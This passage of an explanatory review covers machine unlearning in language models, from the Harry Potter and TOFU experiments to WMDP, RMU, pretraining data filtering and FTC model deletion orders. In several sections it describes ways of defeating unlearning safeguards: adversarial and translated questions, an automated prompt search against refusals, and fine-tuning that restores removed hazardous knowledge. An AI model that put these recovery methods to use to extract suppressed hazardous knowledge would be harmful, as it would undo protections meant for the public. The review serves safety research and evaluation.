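Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, gradient ascent lowers its score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This factor is only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of a memorised token, but it rises to 0.99 once the probability falls to 1%, and it stays near 1 as the probability shrinks further. Ordinary training, by contrast, slows down as it approaches its goal. Gradient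 ascent changes parameters that also produce the rest of the model's language, so the model eventually writes nonsense.

Jang and colleagues saw some of this damage. Models of every size became considerably worse when made to forget 128 passages at once, but forgetting the same passages in four groups of 32 did almost no harm. Forgetting a few emails lowered the average accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by 0.4 points, while forgetting patent text lowered it by 4.5. As with Hopfield's reversed learning in 1983, a small amount of forgetting sometimes helped. In the best case, accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose from 57.4% to 67.5%.

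### Unlearning Harry Potter

Copyright gave researchers another reason to make language models forget. Developers train these models on internet text that often includes copyrighted books, and by 2023 some developers were facing lawsuits. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, tried to remove all seven Harry Potter novels from Meta's Llama 2 7B.

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich found that gradient ascent didn't suit a whole book, because most of a book's words have nothing to do with its story. If Harry says "My name is Harry", penalising the last word mainly teaches the model not to put a name after "My name is". Names that belong to the story cause a different problem. The model almost always names Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends, so when gradient ascent eventually makes "Ron" unlikely, the model answers "Hermione" instead.

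Eldan and Russinovich wanted to replace each such word with one that a model might predict if it had never read the books. Their method had five steps:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leans even more towards Harry Potter. They called this the reinforced model.
2. Ask GPT-4 to list names and expressions peculiar to the books, with an ordinary replacement for each. This produced about 1,500 pairs, such as "Quidditch" and "Skyball", or "Hogwarts" and "Mystic Academy".
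3. Put the replacements into the text and record how the original model scores each possible next token.
4. Lower the score of every token that the reinforced model, reading the unaltered text, scores more highly. The token that now has the highest score becomes the new "right" answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the unaltered books, with these new answers in place of the real next words.

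The fourth step uses the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{replaced}} - \alpha \max(0,\ v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{replaced}})$$

with $\alpha$ set to 5. Suppose the text says "Harry Potter studies" and the next word is "magic". With Harry's name replaced, the original model might give "magic" a score of 6 and "art" a score of 5, since the surrounding pages are still about wizards. If the reinforced model gives them 9 and 4, the score for "magic" drops to 6 − 5 × 3 = −9, while "art" stays at 5. Fine-tuning then teaches the model that Harry Potter studies art.

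Neither source of new answers was good enough alone. The reinforced model helped little when the original already gave a name a probability near 100%, because further training could hardly raise it. Replacement words alone could make the model forget as much as the full method did, but it then did worse on general tests. They also caused contradictions, such as a character called Harry who introduces himself as Jon. The researchers reduced these by ignoring a replaced name after its first appearance in each block of text.

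Meta had used over 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model. Eldan and Russinovich say their fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, although they also mention half an hour on four GPUs, which would be two GPU-hours.

To measure how much of the books' content remained in the model, they gave it 300 unfinished passages and scored how much its continuations revealed about the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On 30 prompts adapted from these passages, the average probability of a next word specific to Harry Potter fell from 24.4% to 0.6%. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model answered that he was a British actor, writer and director. Its score fell by 2.6 points on one of seven general tests and by 2 or less on the others.

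Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The model still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools and retained the wizards' insult "Mudblood". They thought others might find more, so they published the model and invited people to try.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model trained to forget Harry Potter readily gave facts about him when the questions were in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing Harry Potter was "harder than reported".

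The Russian answers show that the model had kept knowledge that no longer appeared in its English answers, but not that it had kept the novels. For example, one Russian answer identified Dumbledore as a character in J.K. Rowling's books, which a model retrained without the novels would have learned from the rest of the web. Some of the English answers were further than the Russian ones from what such a retrained model would produce. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) records answers denying that Rowling wrote the series, and even that the series exists.

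This happened partly because the text to forget included about a million tokens of artificial blog posts, discussions and encyclopaedia-style entries about the books. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their method might remove more than the novels, and suggested reteaching the model any facts it lost.

The researchers' tests mostly measured knowledge of names and plot. A publisher would also want to know whether the model could still reproduce the novels' sentences, since copyright protects an author's words and not the fact that a character exists. The researchers expected non-fiction to be harder to remove, because it has fewer distinctive names to replace and often consists of ideas.

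### Two hundred authors who never existed

Nobody could check the Harry Potter result against a retrained model, because retraining would have required another 184,000 GPU-hours and a copy of Meta's training data. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) got around this by inventing people for the model to forget. The invented people stood in for private individuals who appear in a single Wikipedia article. Such a person has more reason than a pop star to ask for deletion, and the request is more likely to succeed because the model has seen so little about them.

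TOFU, which stands for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance.

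"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" fine-tuned an existing language model on profiles of 200 fictitious authors, then tested methods for making it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, it fine-tuned another copy of the original model, called the retain model, on only the remaining authors. Making the retain model takes little compute because only the fine-tuning is repeated. It has no information about the forgotten authors because they were invented and appeared only in the fine-tuning data it did not receive.

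TOFU tests whether a model still prefers true answers to false ones. For each question, it takes a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form, and computes the truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\text{wrong}_i)^{1/n_i}}{P(\text{correct})^{1/n}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens, $n$. For example, one author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If the adjusted probability is 0.6 for that answer and averages 0.3 for wrong ones such as romance, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is likely to be higher for a model that was not trained on text about her, because nothing in its training particularly favors the correct answer.

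The benchmark then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the retain model's. The test finds the cut-off where the share of ratios below it differs most between the two models. It then calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A model that had learned about all 200 authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20 it was supposed to forget.

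Maini and colleagues rejected the 2023 competition's approach because training hundreds of language models would require too much computation. TOFU uses one unlearned model and one retain model, and takes its distributions across questions rather than across models.

TOFU tested gradient ascent, two versions that also aimed to protect the retained data, and training the model to reply that it didn't know. None worked. With two authors to forget, every method scored below 0.01 on the paper's test of forgetting, well under the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With more authors, some models scored highly but were useless for anything else. One answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running". The models lost the most knowledge about the other invented authors and less about real ones, while general knowledge sometimes survived almost unchanged.

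### Better scores, recoverable facts

Scores on TOFU improved quickly. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

Some of the progress came from giving gradient ascent a brake. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, multiplies each gradient ascent step by

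$$\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

where $p$ is the answer's current probability, $p_0$ is its probability before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the step has its full size. If $\beta$ is 1 and the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the step is only 2% of that size, so the method stops pushing before it does as much damage.

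But a high forget quality is weaker evidence than it looks. A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, and with two authors the test uses only 40 questions. The unlearned and retain models' shares can differ by up to 12 questions with the p-value still above 0.05. A largest difference of six questions gives a score of 0.766, and five gives 0.919.

The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio came from. Suppose the retain model has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 on two questions, and the unlearned model has 1.5 and 0.5. The distributions are identical, so forget quality is perfect, even though the unlearned model favors the true answer on the second question and the retain model doesn't.

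Other measures of forgetting can mislead even more. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about people's postcodes with nonsense and scored 100% for forgetting. A method that used the model's scores for possible next tokens recovered 97% of the postcodes.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether high scores on TOFU meant that the facts were hard to recover. They posted the paper in August 2026, and Microsoft Research publicised it that November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, about all 200 authors. They then used four methods to make it forget two of them, and tried to recover the answers by asking the 40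 questions in eight adversarial ways.

| Method | Forget quality | Tests counted as recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model's probabilities. AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, much as Eldan and Russinovich did. RMU, which comes from work on hazardous knowledge, changes the model's internal representation of the text to be forgotten.

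Unlearning reduced the recovery rate by at most 14.7 points, and the method with the best forget quality was not the one that made facts hardest to recover. Some of the recovered answers are convincing. One model still answered that an invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, and another repeated a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his writing.

The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on another language model, used as a judge, which scored each response from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. One author's parents were a florist and a game developer. An unlearned model gave their jobs as architect and journalist, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge had counted two false answers as recoveries and missed one real leak.

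Some facts are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model trained on nothing about him might well guess that from his name.

Gupta and colleagues don't report the recovery rate for a retain model, so the percentages alone don't show how well the four methods worked. If a model that had never seen the two authors also scored about 70%, NPO would have worked nearly as well as retraining. If it scored 10%, all four methods would have left most of the information in place. The verbatim answers suggest that the second case is closer to the truth.

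Plainly translated questions got much less out of the models than adversarial questions in English. Of 1,116 answers in seven other languages, 33 (about 3%) counted as leaks. This seems to conflict with the Harry Potter model's answers in Russian, but that model's training data covered Harry Potter in many languages, whereas TOFU's fictional authors appear only in English. The translated and English leak rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted leaks in translation differently, by word overlap with a reference answer.

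### Why the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, by four researchers at Princeton, calls unlearning methods "local" if they need only gradients from the forget set. These methods are attractive because the compute they need depends on the size of the forget set, not on the trillions of tokens that remain. The paper argues that no local method can reliably reproduce a model retrained without the forget set unless it uses information about the order in which the original model learned its training data.

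The problem can be seen in the one-parameter model that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it learns. It ends at 8 if it learns 8 and then 12, but at 7 if it learns 12 and then 8. Retraining without the 12 gives 4 in both cases. Gradient ascent could be used to forget the 12, with each step increasing the parameter's distance from 12 by a tenth.

| Gradient ascent steps | Learned 8, then 12 | Learned 12, then 8 |
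|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Five steps are about right for one model and seven for the other. Someone who has only the finished model and the 12 can't tell which number to use. Continuing makes matters worse, because the gap between the two models also grows by a tenth with each step and would be 117 after 50 steps.

The Princeton researchers proved a general version of this for linear regression with more parameters than the data require. When two models are trained on the same data sets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, the difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially, so at most one of them can remain close to any given retrained model.

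Nobody has proved the same for language models, so the researchers tested five, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and the researchers trained on them first, second, third or last. They then applied gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO in the same way each time.

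The models diverged within a few steps. In some cases, changing when the model learned the refusals altered the effect of unlearning on mathematical accuracy by over 20 percentage points. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unwanted answer and then unlearned one. Training order affected whether it also lost the other wording, which happened with two of the six orders tested.

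One could object that the theorem uses the wrong standard. If training order matters, perhaps each of the two models should match a model retrained on the remaining data in the order that model originally learned it, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The experiments are less open to this objection because the other three stages always came in the same order, so leaving out the refusals gives the same training sequence in every case. But the researchers measured only how far the models were from each other, not how far any of them was from a retrained one.

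Models are also slow to forget recent material, which affects how well results on TOFU apply to real requests. A model normally learns TOFU's fictitious authors last, just before unlearning begins, whereas a private person's web page is usually somewhere in the original training data, followed by several later stages of training. A method may therefore behave quite differently on the two.

The Princeton researchers conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the order of training, and matching a retrained model. Their result doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data, plan for deletion before training, or come with certificates. Sharded training, for example, can still match retraining exactly. They note that methods using retained data are hard to scale, and call for rethinking the definition of unlearning for models whose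 training history is unknown.

That seems to go further than the evidence requires. The definition that Ginart and colleagues gave in 2019 still makes sense for language models, because it compares the result with what the original training procedure would have produced without the deleted data, and that procedure can include a fixed order of stages. The Princeton result casts doubt on whether the definition can be met with little computation, using only the finished model and the text to be forgotten.

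Yoon and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. They accept that retraining a leading language model is often impossible in practice, but think that adopting an easier standard only hides what a method can guarantee. When there is no retrained model to compare with, they want researchers to justify any substitute they use or to call their aim something else, such as non-disclosure.

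## Removing hazardous knowledge, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, researchers also tried to make language models forget knowledge that could help with a biological or cyber attack. This kind of unlearning is meant to benefit the public, and the model's owner decides what to remove, whereas a request to remove an address or a novel comes from the person it belongs to.

Security was already one of Cao and Yang's motives in 2015, but they were repairing detectors that had learned from bad examples, whereas hazardous knowledge usually comes from reliable sources. A model that can answer expert questions about viruses may have learned the answers from textbooks, journal articles and news reports, and no one could list them all. Researchers can therefore use only a sample of such text for unlearning, and the unlearning has to extend to questions that the sample doesn't answer.

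### Questions that stop short of the hazard

By 2024 the leading laboratories were testing their models for hazardous abilities, but mostly in private and on a few specific routes to an attack. Outside researchers had no shared way to tell whether unlearning worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test for this, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to make.

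Publishing questions about how to make weapons would help people who want to make them, so WMDP tests related knowledge that is less dangerous. A question may cover something an attacker would have to learn first, a closely related topic, or one component of an attack. The paper's scale runs from harmless facts, such as that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, to instructions for making a weapon. WMDP tests knowledge between these extremes, such as expert-level virology. Li and colleagues expected a model that lost this knowledge to lose much of the more dangerous knowledge too. They mostly chose knowledge that is useful for attacks, because a model that forgot safety procedures would be less useful to legitimate laboratories.

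Academics and technical consultants worked out the stages of an attack in each field and wrote questions about those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question. The team dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive and took legal advice on export controls. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test.

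A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that can may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### Pushing activations towards a random point

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations, while ordinary text produces nearly the same ones as before. The loss has one part for each aim:

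$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t \,\in\, \text{hazardous text}} \; \| h(t) - c\,u \|^2$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t \,\in\, \text{ordinary text}} \; \| h(t) - h_0(t) \|^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $h(t)$ is the activations that token $t$ produces at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the activations it produced there in the original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction kept fixed during training, $c$ sets how far in that direction the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims.

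Suppose the layer had only two activations, $u$ was (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ was 10, so the target was (6, 8). A token from a virology paper that produced (1, −2) would have a forget loss of 5² + 10² = 125, and training would move its activations towards the target. An ordinary token that produced (2, 1) before training and now produced (2.1, 0.9) would have a retain loss of only 0.02. But with $\alpha$ at 1,000, this would count as 20, so training couldn't move the activations for ordinary text very far.

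Every hazardous token has the same target, so later layers have difficulty distinguishing between them. The experiments also suggested that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. Unlike gradient ascent, this method has a fixed target, so it doesn't keep changing the model indefinitely. It also takes fairly little compute, because it changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

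Li and colleagues built the forget set from the biology papers their questions were based on and relevant passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, but left out the questions themselves. They had collected harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain set, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, since text too close to the forget set could reteach the model some of what it had unlearned. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities.

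### What the scores measure

They tested RMU on three language models with freely available weights. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
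| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Random guessing would give 25%. Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that lowered its biology score the most, to 43.8%, also cut its score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU left that conversation score at 7.10. Zephyr scored about as well on the 122 private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which is good evidence that unlearning knowledge close to the hazard also affects more sensitive facts.

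Zephyr's average MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though the questions are introductory. It did about as well as before in college biology and computer science. If every subject counts equally, a fall of 30 points in two of 57 subjects lowers the average by only about one point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, and partly blame the Wikipedia articles, which give it no information about where harmless virology ends.

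WMDP scores are also hard to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Someone who knew no biology could therefore beat all three unlearned models. A model retrained without the hazardous material could still use clues like this. Compared with that standard, a score near 25% suggests that RMU removes too much, disrupting the model's handling of the question as well as its knowledge of the answer.

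Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two questions it normally refused. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Even so, Li and colleagues wrote that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it changes only three layers.

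Later researchers have mostly shared that doubt. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise it adds when the model processes hazardous text. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, classifies RMU as suppression.

WMDP and RMU are both still in use. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared a new method with RMU on Zephyr-7B and a smaller model, and counted the new method's lower WMDP scores as an improvement. Once a score is below what guessing from the length of the answers would achieve, it's doubtful that lowering it further means more forgetting.

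### When attackers can train the model themselves

Researchers have since recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from unlearned models with modest further training. According to Barez and colleagues, even training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text can be enough. Such text doesn't contain the recovered knowledge, so the models must have retained it.

How much relearning matters depends on who has the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a model and before the customer can use it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it as they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li and colleagues thought unlearning would at least stop people from misusing an open-weight model that hadn't been trained further, but they left relearning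 to future work.

This explains an apparent disagreement between two surveys. Ren and colleagues suggest that privacy law may require true removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, say that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model. They also say that no method they reviewed reliably achieves it. Ren and colleagues' view is reasonable for a model on a company's servers, where an attacker sees only its answers, if the suppression withstands clever prompts. For a model that anyone can download, Shankar and colleagues are right that suppression isn't enough.

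### Leaving the material out of training

Another approach is to keep hazardous text out of the training data. Li and colleagues considered this in 2024 and objected that an attacker could put the information back by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning, but the amount needed is very different for the two methods.

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch to measure it. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, with or without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

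1. Search each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Keep the document if it contains fewer than two of them. Over 90% of documents passed at this stage.
2. Give the rest to a small classifier, trained on examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text, and discard those that it scores as hazardous.

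Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. Much of the discarded text must have been harmless biology, but the researchers found no loss of ability in other subjects.

To test for knowledge without rewarding guesswork, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model scored each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, filtering lowered scores, but slightly less than circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also scrambles activations on harmful text. This is what one would expect if the filtered models don't know the answers but can still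 make a sensible guess.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on WMDP's collection of biology papers. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking.

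In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors, and they admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle, because WMDP was expensive to make and dangerous material would be harder to collect. Someone who had already collected it would also need the model less.

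The experiment favoured filtering in one respect, because the blocklist came from the same collection as the test, so the filter targeted the right subjects. In practice, a developer has to decide what counts as hazardous without knowing the test in advance, and O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't try to solve that problem.

These models also allow a comparison that was not possible for Harry Potter. A filtered model is in effect a model retrained without the forget set, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using theirs to study unlearning. But making an unlearned model match a filtered one would not be enough to prevent misuse, because the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, although no defence withstood further training combined with supplied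 text. Some suppression beyond what retraining achieves is therefore an advantage for hazardous knowledge, though it is a mistake for a person's data.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

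Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text could leave a model easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is that technical facts are precise and may appear in only a few documents, while a model can infer how to be rude from almost any text.

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy above random guessing fell by a third on a test of harmful abilities, while useful abilities were preserved. By the same measure, RMU had cut Zephyr's biology score by 84%. The larger drop doesn't show that RMU is the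 better method, because the tests were different and part of Zephyr's drop probably came from disruption.

Filtering whole documents is crude, because an otherwise useful page often contains a few unwanted sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this reduced performance on medical text about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Filtering had more effect in larger models, which is encouraging for developers, whose models are far larger than these.

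Gradient ascent also has a new use. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated it with ordinary training on filtered data, so that the model kept unlearning medicine while it learned everything else. They then fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models on medical papers. Models trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens as models trained with filtering alone to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Stronger suppression made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

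Like sharded training, all these methods have the drawback that the developer has to plan ahead. If someone discovers a new hazard after training, or finds that the filter missed something, the developer has to choose between a new training run and unlearning.

### Can a model forget a capability?

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can control what a model is able to do, however well it removes particular data. They argue mainly that a capability isn't stored as a list of facts. A model that has forgotten how to exploit a certain security flaw may still understand programming well enough to work it out again, just as a chemist who has forgotten one recipe can derive another from general principles. Developers want models to keep this general knowledge.

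WMDP was partly an answer to this problem, since it targets the components of an attack as well as the finished product. Results on the private questions show that unlearning the components affects neighbouring facts, but not whether the model could rebuild those facts by reasoning, because each question requires only a single choice. Barez and colleagues survey the problem but don't test it. Their argument probably applies less to details that scientists could find only by experiment. It applies more to cybersecurity, where a model can often try an idea and see whether it works, and it gets stronger as models get better at reasoning.

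Another objection is that the same knowledge helps protect people. Virologists need it to develop vaccines, and security staff need to know how attacks work. In reply, Li and colleagues propose keeping two versions of the model, an unlearned one for ordinary users and the original for approved researchers. The company would then have to check who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variation that uses filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use text in its prompt. A company could give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

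Neither reply helps with open-weight models, because everyone gets the same model. Access would also require someone's approval, which a student or a small laboratory might find hard to get. Anthropic has experimented with a method called GRAM, meant to build such access control into the model itself. It says the research is early and that it hasn't tested GRAM on its largest models or applied it to any version of Claude. It also says that some dual-use abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. RMU's effect on introductory virology suggests that this difficulty is real.

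Forgetting can also weaken a model's own safeguards. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to notice one in the code it writes. It could also be worse at recognising a dangerous request. A company could use a second model that still has this knowledge to check requests and code, but people who download the weights would not have to run it.

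Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities, and call privacy its most viable use. That comparison is only partly convincing. A known set of records is easier to specify than a capability, but the experiments with invented authors show that removing known records from a language model is also unreliable. A model that has merely stopped revealing a person's data may not satisfy their right to erasure, whereas a company that wants to make an attack harder can get some benefit from imperfect suppression. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they describe unlearning as one part of a broader set of safeguards.

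### What developers report using

Several developers have reported filtering the training data of released models. The model card for *gpt-oss*, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, says that the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half.

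Filtering is also the usual safeguard in models trained on biological sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. A filter for sequences is easier to define than one for web text because the databases already label which sequences come from viruses.

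Some filters target material unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. It lists data filtering and later safety training as the developer's safety measures, with no mention of unlearning.

Outsiders can't judge how well most of this works. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies could certainly filter their data but that it was unclear whether they did. She said they avoid revealing such details because of competition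 and copyright concerns.

There is even less evidence of unlearning in released products. Li and colleagues published their unlearned models for research. According to the accounts of gpt-oss, Evo 2, ESM3-open and Beam, filtering kept unwanted material out, but these accounts don't establish whether any developer also uses RMU or a similar method before release.

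## What regulators have required of trained models, 2019 to 2026

The best-known orders against trained models required companies to delete the models rather than make them forget anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive and unfair business practices, has issued several of these model deletion orders since 2019. European data protection authorities can also order a company to delete a model, but their joint guidance mentions unlearning only as an option a company might try.

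### Everalbum and the fruits of deception

In 2019 the FTC ruled against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data through a Facebook app. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), about 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also gathered information about 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The FTC gave the firm ten days to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it. The order probably had little practical effect on the firm, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The firm's former chief executive and the app's developer accepted similar terms in settlements with the FTC.

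In 2021 the FTC imposed the same remedy on Everalbum, which was still in business. In February 2017 the company had added a feature to Ever, its photo storage app, that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. A help article later told users that the feature stayed off unless they turned it on. According to the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the FTC alleged that this was false until April 2019 for users outside the European Union, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, noted that the three states had passed their own laws on face recognition and that Everalbum had been more careful there.

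Everalbum also used the photos to develop technology it could sell. According to the FTC's complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 it combined millions of facial images from users' photos with facial images from public collections to make four new data sets. Technology developed with one of these data sets went into both the app and the services Everalbum sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

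The main reason for destroying the models was that the people whose faces were in the data sets had never agreed to this use. The company had also promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. However, the scripts that selected faces for the data sets skipped accounts that were already closed.

Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy the photos and videos from closed accounts within 30 days. It had 90 days to destroy its face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe individual faces, except those of users who gave their consent. It also had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric data, regardless of consent.

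That last requirement depends on how the company developed a model, so even perfect unlearning wouldn't have satisfied it. A model with all influence from Ever users' photos removed would still have been developed partly with those photos. But the order left Everalbum free to train new models on images it had obtained properly. Doing so would produce the retrained model that researchers use as their standard for unlearning, with every Ever user's photos as the forget set.

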